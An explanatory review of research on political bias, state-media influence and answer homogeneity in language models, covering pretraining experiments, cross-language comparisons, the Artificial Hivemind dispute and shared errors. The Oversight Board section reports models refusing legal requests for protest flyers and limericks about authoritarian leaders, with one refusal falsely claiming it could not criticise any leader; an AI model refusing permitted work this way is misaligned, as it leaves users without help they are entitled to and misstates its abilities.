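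Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, go further and argue that bias for or against countries originates in post-training. They tested seven pairs of base and post-trained models on invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Post-training moved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of China. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction expected from its maker's country, although with so few families this could be chance.

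The test may be bad at detecting what base models have learned, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. A multiple-choice question is an odd text for a base model to continue. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an earlier OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions, which doesn't mean that it opposed everything. Negated statements, like those Ceron and colleagues used, partly guard against this problem, but a weak or neutral result from a base model is still poor evidence that it learned nothing from pretraining.

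Other experiments show that the effects of pretraining persist through later stages. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Two of them, one built on each, came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model favored "Freedom". The researchers traced the difference to the base models and reproduced it by training their own reward models. This is also evidence against the idea that all base models have the same values. Meta and Google do not publish their corpora, so it is unclear whether different text caused the difference.

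*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked stereotypes, rather than political stances, across more than 780 checkpoints saved during training. In one OLMo 2 model, most of the stereotyping appeared in the first 7 per cent of pretraining, and it changed little in post-training. Models preferred a stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words occurred together more often in the corpus, as one would expect from Resnik's argument. Training on 25 mixtures of data produced broadly similar results. But one mixture of two corpora led to a higher stereotype score than either corpus alone, so developers cannot assume that mixing two sources will produce an intermediate score.

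In Tam's comparison, the Llama model answered political prompts after post-training with balanced summaries instead of adopting a partisan voice. But Tam could still find a pattern of activity inside the model that distinguished Republican from Democratic text, and earlier experiments had shown that strengthening it could make the model's writing more partisan. This suggests that pretraining teaches a model to write like people of many political views, and post-training determines which of those voices it uses by default.

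That default is often neutral. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three models and found that the share of neutral answers rose with post-training from 3 to 22 per cent for Gemma, 0 to 11 per cent for Llama and 5 to 16 per cent for Qwen. But *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies found post-trained models leaning further left than their base versions. Those studies mostly used political quizzes, and Tam thinks that forcing models to choose may itself create the measured lean. Both results could be right if post-training makes models more likely to decline to take sides, but also more likely to pick the left-leaning answer when a quiz forces them to choose.

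To measure how much a corpus affects a model's political answers, researchers could train identical models from scratch on corpora that differed only in their mix of political content, then give them all the same post-training. That would be expensive for large models. A cheaper test is to train an existing model further on one kind of political text and see whether its answers change, as researchers have done with Chinese state media.

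## Chinese state media in the training data of Western models

China's central government scripts some of the articles that Chinese newspapers print as news. Researchers can recognize the scripted wording, so they can search for it in training data and test whether it affects a model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in six studies, published in Nature as *State media control influences large language models*. They argue that governments that control their national media already influence American chatbots without any power over the companies that make them. The influence they describe does not depend on any law about AI, although Chinese law also regulates the training data of chatbots offered to the public in China.

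### State text in the corpora

The first study searched CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from the Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use. The researchers had two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 scripted newspaper articles. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They compared both with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX by counting shared sequences of five words. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure is:

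similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

If an article has 400 sequences, a web page has 900, and they share 120, their similarity is 120/√(400 × 900), or 0.2, the lowest score the researchers counted as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

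About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

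The researchers point out that 1.64 per cent is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is a little unfair, because it includes copies of state text from anywhere on the web but includes Wikipedia's text only from Wikipedia's own site. When they also searched for copies of Wikipedia's text, the ratio fell to 12. A match also doesn't mean that a whole document is propaganda. Most matching documents share only some passages with state media, and a page that quotes an official statement to criticize it could match too.

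Repetition can make one view the majority in a corpus. Suppose 24 per cent of the documents about an institution repeat favourable state text, and the rest are evenly divided between favourable and unfavourable. Favourable documents then make up 24 + 38 = 62 per cent, and an idealised model that always gave its most likely answer would always be favourable. In the Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Esade Business School suggests that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. He worked on neither of the studies the article covers.

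OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested for signs that their models had memorized state text. The researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it closely reproduced the other ten. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases. They completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often than the state phrases. By the researchers' measure, the state phrases were also harder to predict than the others, although official language is formulaic and a model might have guessed some endings. The models had therefore very probably seen state text in training, but the test cannot show how much they saw or whether it changed their opinions.

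### The pretraining experiment

In the third study the researchers changed what a model had learned and measured the result. They used Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model whose parameters Meta had published, and which had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents, in three separate versions:

- scripted news articles
- articles that were not scripted but came from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic, year and length
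- documents of similar length from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated text

The researchers then taught every version to follow instructions, using the same English examples, and gave each one 144 Chinese-language prompts about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction training. If the extra text had made no difference, the answers would have been judged more favourable about half the time. For the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was almost 80 per cent.

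The other two corpora are needed to interpret this result, since any Chinese text might make a model friendlier to China's government, perhaps because people who write in Chinese are friendlier to it on average. All three corpora had this effect, but the scripted articles had the largest. This is unlikely to be simply because they were about politics. The CulturaX documents could be about anything, but the matched news articles covered similar topics to the scripted ones and still had a weaker effect. This comparison is the best causal evidence in the paper. It may understate the state's influence, because the state controls the media that published both sets of news, and the difference between them reflects only the scripting.

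The researchers illustrate the effect with answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?":

| Extra training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| 64,000 CulturaX documents | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| 64,000 unscripted news articles | No, it has a hybrid system in which party and government are separate |
| 64,000 scripted news articles | No, it is a democracy that fully reflects "people's democracy" |

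State text would probably change a commercial model's answers less easily than it changed Llama 2's in the experiment. Llama 2 was small and weak in Chinese, so the new text had few existing associations to compete with. It was also trained on the state text last, and later text tends to influence a model more. Every added document in the first version was scripted, whereas fewer than 2 in 100 Chinese documents in CulturaX contain matching text. The 80 per cent figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

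### The same question in two languages

The extra training affected answers most in Chinese. The effect was also strong in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, but weaker in English. If commercial models have learned from state media in the same way, they should be more favourable to China's government when people question them in Chinese.

To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and had nine assistants pick the more favourable answer without knowing which was which. They picked the one that began in Chinese 75 per cent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they picked it 53 per cent of the time, which is hardly different from chance. The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more systems:

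| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic each judged their own company's answers, but correcting the results against human judgements barely changed them. Answers in Chinese were also often more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but not to Britain or the United States, so the models were not simply more polite about every government.

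The fifth study took real users' questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites and from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Half of the political requests in the WildChat sample were for help with writing such as school essays and work documents, so some of the slant may end up in text that people submit as their own.

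These comparisons cannot rule out other causes. Chinese speakers may approve of their government for reasons unrelated to state media, and a chatbot may adjust its answers to the kind of reader it associates with a language. The sixth study addresses this by examining other countries.

### Thirty-seven other countries

The researchers chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its official language. Spanish would not work, because no single government controls most Spanish-language news. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in the national language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models were about equally favourable in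 both languages, and the GPT models were, if anything, more critical in the national language.

The same gap does not appear in free countries, so patriotism alone does not explain the Chinese results. Models may also write blander answers in languages they know badly, such as Turkmen, but this explanation is less likely because the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The study still shows only a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. Repeating the pretraining experiment with other governments' media would be a stronger test, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, should make this easier.

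The four models in the paper are old, so the researchers repeated several of the studies with newer ones. *Cross-National Audit*, on their companion site, covers seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. The judges this time were six models, which *Model Audit* lists as coming from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and DeepSeek. Using a panel partly meets Hall's objection to companies' models grading themselves. The researchers' article for the political science site Good Authority shows the same relationship with press freedom for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. The researchers also found that the newer models remained more favourable to China in Chinese and completed state phrases more often than the older models had.

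### False statements and favourable framing

All these percentages measure favourability, not accuracy. The comparison is with English answers, which are not a neutral baseline because the English-language web has slants of its own. A more favourable answer could be the more accurate one, for instance if it mentioned a real fall in poverty that the English answer left out.

Some of the examples contain errors. The version of Llama 2 trained on unscripted news described party and government in China as separate, which is false because the Communist Party controls the state. Calling China a democracy is harder to classify. The claim is false if democracy requires competitive elections for national leaders, but the Party defines the word differently, and the model used the Party's definition without mentioning the usual one.

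Other answers differ only in framing. According to the Associated Press, when the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, its answer was that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, its answer was that it depends on the definition of democracy. Both answers are true, but they would give readers different impressions, as with Kelly's bias of representation.

Tests of Chinese-made models by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, show the same difference. The Decoder reports that Alibaba's Qwen made a factual error when it confirmed a claim about missing notifications that an election commission had contradicted. When asked about a disputed reef in the South China Sea, all five Chinese models repeated Beijing's position and left out the Philippines'. That omission can mislead readers even if the answer describes Beijing's position correctly.

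Waight and colleagues object to state influence on chatbots mainly because it hides the source, "effectively laundering government-manipulated content into ostensibly objective text". People who read a party newspaper can allow for its politics, but people who ask ChatGPT may not know they need to. This objection applies to true statements as well as false ones, and it applies whether or not a government intended the influence. The researchers found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots in this way.

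### Criticizing leaders at home and abroad

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a July report from the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, examined a different kind of behaviour. The board put seven kinds of request to ten models, in English only. It compared five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). Two of the requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 34 per cent of these requests when they concerned the restrictive countries and 14 per cent when they concerned the others, but the average conceals large differences:

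| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III all five times it was asked for each, but never wrote one against Xi, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. One refusal included the false claim that Claude could not write a flyer criticizing "any other specific political leader".

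The board's other results suggest that most of the Western models were cautious about authoritarian governments rather than supportive of them. When the board asked for yes-or-no opinions, the models that answered were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the freer places, but less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The reluctance to recommend protest seems partly to reflect concern about risk, which was mentioned in 57 per cent of the answers that advised against protest in restrictive countries, compared with 12 per cent for the freer places. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi, but whenever it gave an opinion on supporting the authorities in a restrictive country, it answered no, nearly always citing human rights. However, as the board warns, a model's account of its reasons is unreliable.

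The board worries that someone in Brisbane might be unable to get help with a flyer against the Chinese government, although such a flyer is legal in Australia. Its test doesn't quite show this, because the flyer prompt described a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably have assumed that the user was in Thailand, where insulting the king is a crime. The board sent its requests from Australia but did not mention that in the prompts. The limericks are better evidence because that prompt mentioned no protest. The models generally refused them less often than the flyers. Asking for a flyer for a protest in Brisbane would have tested the claim directly.

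The board also could not determine what caused the refusals. State media in the training data might contribute, but Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company and behaved very differently, which suggests that later training matters more. The board's results are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. A model can give critical opinions of China's government in English and more favourable ones in Chinese, and still refuse to write a protest flyer in either language.

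### One model, several stances

Some models have no single stance on China's political system, if a translated question counts as the same question. GPT-4o's answers differed by language in a consistent direction, so a researcher who tested it only in English would miss part of its behaviour.

Models from different companies can behave alike in the same language. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both became more favourable to China in Chinese, as one would expect if both companies had collected their Chinese text from much the same web. But models that shift in the same direction can still differ in how favourable they are. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of their prompts, in both languages. When asked the board's questions in English, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a favourable opinion of the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers, while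 Grok 4 Fast did so in 2 per cent of its 60.

Two models can therefore take different stances in the same language, but their answers may be less independent than they look. If someone asks ChatGPT about the Communist Party in Chinese and then checks the answer with Claude, also in Chinese, the two may agree partly because both were trained on copies of the same article. Asking ChatGPT again in English might reveal more disagreement than switching to another company's chatbot.

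## The dispute over whether different models give the same answers

Checking one chatbot's answer with a second is useful only if the second might answer differently. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that different companies' models often write strikingly similar text, even when a request has countless good answers. It won a best paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2025). A critique in September 2026 challenged most of the evidence, and Jiang and colleagues revised some of the paper's wording the following month.

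### A hundred open-ended requests

The researchers started with 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They used GPT-4o to pick out about 26,000 that have many acceptable answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time or for a motto. They chose 100 of these, had people confirm that they were open-ended, and tried them on more than 70 models. The paper covers 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that allowed its answers to vary.

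To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. If each list had only two numbers, two answers with the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

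Two different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. The paper gives these figures as percentages, but they don't measure the share of answers that were the same. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Each model's own answers to a request also tended to be similar. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8.

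Some of the overlap was word for word. In descriptions of a range of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though a match between two models from one developer is less surprising.

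### How similar should answers to the same question be?

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that almost any set of answers looks uniform when compared with answers to different requests. Two poets who both write a sentence about time will use the same language and some of the same words, however original they are. A fairer comparison is with answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief.

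Jiang and colleagues shared the answers of 43 of their models, and the critics sorted these by idea in two ways. They grouped the embeddings into clusters, and they also had Claude Fable 5 read a sample of the answers and label the main idea of each. Answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Many passed 0.8, the level that the original paper treated as a sign of convergence:

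| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustered) | 32% |
| Same request, same model | 61% |

The last figure comes from the original paper and a sampling method meant to increase variety. It is two to three times as high as the figures for different ideas, so part of the effect remains. But those pairs come from a single model, so they are better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different models give similar answers. The original paper's lowest average for a pair of different models is 0.71, which is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. Two models could perhaps average 0.71 while seldom giving the same idea.

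The metaphors are better evidence of agreement between models. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors for time on a two-dimensional chart and described "just two primary clusters", one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 more recent models and had Claude label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors. For the original 43 models, the figures were 90.2 per cent for rivers and only 3.3 per cent for weaving.

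The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the models' answers were still similar. Two answers drawn at random from the newer set will both mention a river about 65 per cent of the time (0.805²). However, time was an unusually strong example of this repetition. By the original paper's measure, models repeated themselves more about time than about any of the eleven other topics the critics tried, including love, travel and food.

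The most serious gap is that neither team knows how people would have answered. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and if nine people in ten would also think of it first, the models are only reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and discarded them. Evidence from other creative tasks supports the hivemind claim. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) quotes a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do.

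In another measurement from the original paper, the researchers took, for each request, the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model's answers formed a separate group, and about 22 if nobody could tell the models apart. This measurement also lacks a comparison with human authors, so it is hard to say whether eight out of 25 is a lot.

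### Can a better prompt fix it?

The two teams also disagreed about the remedy. The original team had tried a sampling method designed for variety, found that it barely helped, and concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one method is weak evidence about the others. Schaeffer had also argued in an earlier paper that this method doesn't increase variety at all.

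They then tried changing the prompt. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, for example, made the embeddings of their answers much more varied. Among answers that Claude could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the share of answers that Claude could not classify roughly doubled. The new prompts evidently made models use the most common idea less often, but it is less clear that they produced more ideas or better ones.

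In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues revised their paper without changing the similarity scores. The caption about two clusters now refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". They now call the comparison with answers to different requests "not a matched baseline" and present changes to training as one part of a broader remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the published evidence doesn't establish the hivemind, not that they have shown it to be an illusion.

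### Where the sameness begins

If models do converge, similar training text is an obvious possible cause. Jiang and colleagues mention it, along with text that other models generated, but do not settle on a cause. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the stage of training at which convergence begins.

The researchers first gave the same 100 requests to four open models after each stage of post-training. In two versions of OLMo 3, the average similarity among a model's own answers was already 0.79 and 0.81 after the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers. Later stages raised it only to 0.83 and 0.84. The researchers conclude that convergence is in place before developers train a model on anyone's preferences. This conclusion fits OLMo better than the two Tülu 3 models, which are based on Meta's Llama. The Tülu models scored 0.71 and 0.73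 after the first stage, close to the level for answers with different ideas, and rose to about 0.81 later.

Their experiments with metaphors are more convincing. They taught a Llama base model to follow instructions using about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these were metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The model still favoured certain metaphors for those topics, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia, which it had presumably learned in pretraining. When the researchers added one example of the favoured metaphor for each topic, that metaphor's average share of the answers rose from 39 to 69 per cent. When they instead added one odd metaphor about food for each topic, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not use it.

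Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their conclusion is a little too strong, because the model did learn to compare time to a sandwich once the example appeared five to seven times. Commercial post-training uses far more examples than this experiment did, so a company could probably introduce a new habit by repeating examples of it.

The researchers also tested base models directly. When they asked a Llama base model simply to complete a metaphor about time, its suggestions included a rubber band and a worm. When they began the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot might, base models from three developers settled on favourites:

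| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |

Models can therefore be very repetitive without agreeing with one another. Llama and OLMo each gave predictable answers about time, but Llama's answers differed from OLMo's. On doubt and on language, the most common answer was the same for all three models.

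In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often something appears in the corpus does not by itself predict which answers models converge on, though they have yet to study the corpora directly. For example, "time is money" is probably a much more common phrase than "time is a river", yet only 4 per cent of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues labelled compared time to a currency. This may be because a model learns which words tend to follow a request for a metaphor, and people who are trying to sound poetic seldom mention money. Similar proportions of a topic in different corpora, such as the political content of the three described earlier, are therefore not enough to predict that two models will give the same answer.

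Recent training corpora also include text written by chatbots. Of the three base models, Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have included more chatbot-like text. If so, some of what models seem to share from human writing may come from earlier chatbots.

### From metaphors to policies

An experiment on metaphors is weak evidence about beliefs, because calling time a river doesn't mean believing that it is one. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, came closer to beliefs by asking models for the best or most promising response to the climate crisis, in 64 different wordings. They compared the base and post-trained versions of eight families of open models. Post-training made the models much more likely to mention renewable energy and less likely to mention nuclear energy, political approaches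 or alternative economic systems. When asked about poverty and homelessness, post-trained models mentioned a universal basic income more often and reforms of pensions or renting less often.

The paper describes renewable energy as about 45 times more likely to appear in the answers of large post-trained models than in those of small base models. This figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10 per cent of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives 5 to 1, or 83 per cent of answers, which is a large increase but about eightfold rather than 45-fold.

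Peter and colleagues attribute the narrowing to post-training, whereas Fortier and colleagues trace it to pretraining. Both could be right if a base model gives several answers often and post-training makes one of them the default. Tam suggested something similar about the political voices that a base model can imitate.

Reward models may contribute to this. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less well for answers that people rated about equally or disagreed on. If a reward model gives a higher score to one of two answers that people like equally, training will push the language model towards that answer every time.

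A narrower range of answers isn't always worse. Many of the prompts asked for one sentence about the best solution, and a model that has correctly identified that solution should repeat it. But experts disagree about climate policy partly because their values differ, and a model that almost never mentions political change in effect favors one side. Later training can reverse such tendencies. The newer commercial models in the study mentioned nuclear power much more often than the older open ones.

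### Fewer claims than a web search

To measure the range of factual information that models provide, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models. The topics included nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. Another model split the answers into 70 million separate claims, and software grouped together claims that implied each other. The researchers call the range of distinct claims epistemic diversity, and measure it with a formula that ecologists use to count species:

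diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one claim makes up 97 per cent and the other three make up 1 per cent each, the diversity is about 1.2, because a reader would rarely come across the other three.

Newer models gave more diverse answers than older ones in every family except Qwen. This is evidence against the fear that each generation of models will cover less of the world's knowledge than the last. But GPT-5, the most diverse model, still had a lower average diversity score (2,621) than the top pages from a Google search (3,110, or 18.7 per cent more). The true gap is probably larger, because the method of matching sample sizes tends to understate the diversity of the search results. Letting models draw on web pages raised the typical score from about 940 to 1,600.

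Smaller models gave more diverse answers than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so make a narrower set of statements. Another possible explanation is that small models make more mistakes. If a small model gives six different dates for the fall of the Berlin Wall and a large one always gives the right date, the small model will score higher on diversity. The researchers acknowledge that diversity has to be considered alongside accuracy. Mistakes are a less likely explanation for the rise in diversity over time, since newer models generally make fewer of them.

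These scores measure the variety within each model's answers, not whether different models make the same claims. Two models could each make 2,000 claims and have none in common. Another of the study's results does suggest that the models share a gap. On topics from eight countries, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and did not reflect the local articles more for any of them. The researchers asked their questions in English, which may explain part of this. Someone who asked a second chatbot the same question in English would be unlikely to discover what the first had left out.

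### Agreement on wrong answers

Two models that each answer 95 per cent of questions correctly must agree on at least 90 per cent of them, and nobody would complain about that. To find out whether models also share mistakes, Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice tests with known answers and looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards:

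| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more of their errors, as one would expect. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

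Better models make more similar mistakes, perhaps partly because they have stopped making the absurd ones. Suppose a question has one right answer, one tempting wrong answer and two absurd ones. Two weak models that each pick a wrong answer at random will match a third of the time. Two strong models will both rule out the absurd answers, so if both are wrong, they must both have chosen the tempting one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others.

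Similar training text may be another reason. Krestnikov's small models learned a consistent error about as well as the truth, and a more capable model may pick up more of the mistakes that are common on the web. The answer key may also sometimes be wrong, in which case good models would agree on the correct answer and the test would count their agreement as a shared mistake.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, as are the answers to different requests in the hivemind study. Exam writers choose tempting wrong options, so students probably share mistakes too. Giving people the same questions would show how much of the agreement is specific to AI.

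Whatever the cause, shared mistakes matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company, instead of the official answer key, to grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. This effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. The finding supports Hall's objection to companies grading their own chatbots for political slant, and suggests that using a rival's model as the judge solves only part of the problem.

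The researchers also simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the employers used 20 different language models to score real CVs, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model underrates can't rely on getting a fairer score from the others.

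### What three opinions are worth

Suppose three chatbots each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be right on 51.2 per cent of questions (0.8³) and all three wrong on 0.8 per cent (0.2³). They will therefore all agree on 52 per cent of questions, and be right on 98 per cent of those.

Now suppose that one question in ten concerns a popular myth that all three chatbots repeat. Each chatbot is still right on 80 per cent of all questions, so it must be right on eight-ninths of the rest, where its mistakes are independent of the others'. All three will be right on 0.9 × (8/9)³ = 63.2 per cent of questions and all three wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1 per cent.

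| | Independent mistakes | One shared myth in ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority is right | 90% | 87% |
| All three agree | 52% | 73% |
| They are right when all three agree | 98% | 86% |

The chatbots with shared mistakes agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Their unanimous answers are wrong about one time in seven, compared with one time in 65 for chatbots whose mistakes are independent.

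Statisticians have a formula for how many independent sources a group of correlated ones is worth when one averages their answers:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. In this example ρ is about 0.44, so three chatbots are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Adding more chatbots of the same kind would help little, because no number of them would be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 2.25, independent ones. A single source that isn't affected by the myth, such as a census table or a laboratory measurement, could be more useful than another dozen chatbots.

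The calculation works only for questions with a correct answer. If three chatbots all give answers that favour a larger welfare state, their agreement cannot settle whether the welfare state should grow, even if they produced those answers independently.

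## Whether people who use the same models come to think alike

For similar models to make their users think alike, many people would have to use them often enough, and on the same subjects, to encounter a shared slant, and then be persuaded by it. For the effect to build up over the years, later models would also have to be trained on text that earlier models wrote, or that people wrote after consulting them.

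Persuasion alone is not enough to make people think alike, because they can all change their minds without their views getting any closer. Suppose three people rate a policy at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If a chatbot raises every rating by 1, the ratings become 3, 6 and 9, which are as far apart as before. If it instead moves each person a fifth of the way towards a rating of 7, the ratings become 3, 5.4 and 7.8, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 6 to 4.8. Most experiments on AI persuasion report only the average change, which doesn't show whether people's views moved closer together.

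### How often chatbots get the chance

ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), but few conversations with chatbots are about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on political or social questions, spread over many issues.

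Some people discuss politics with a chatbot far more than this, but they are probably the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. But a chatbot may also influence people's values when they ask about something else, such as whether to move to another city for a better job, so counting only political conversations understates how often it has the chance to do so.

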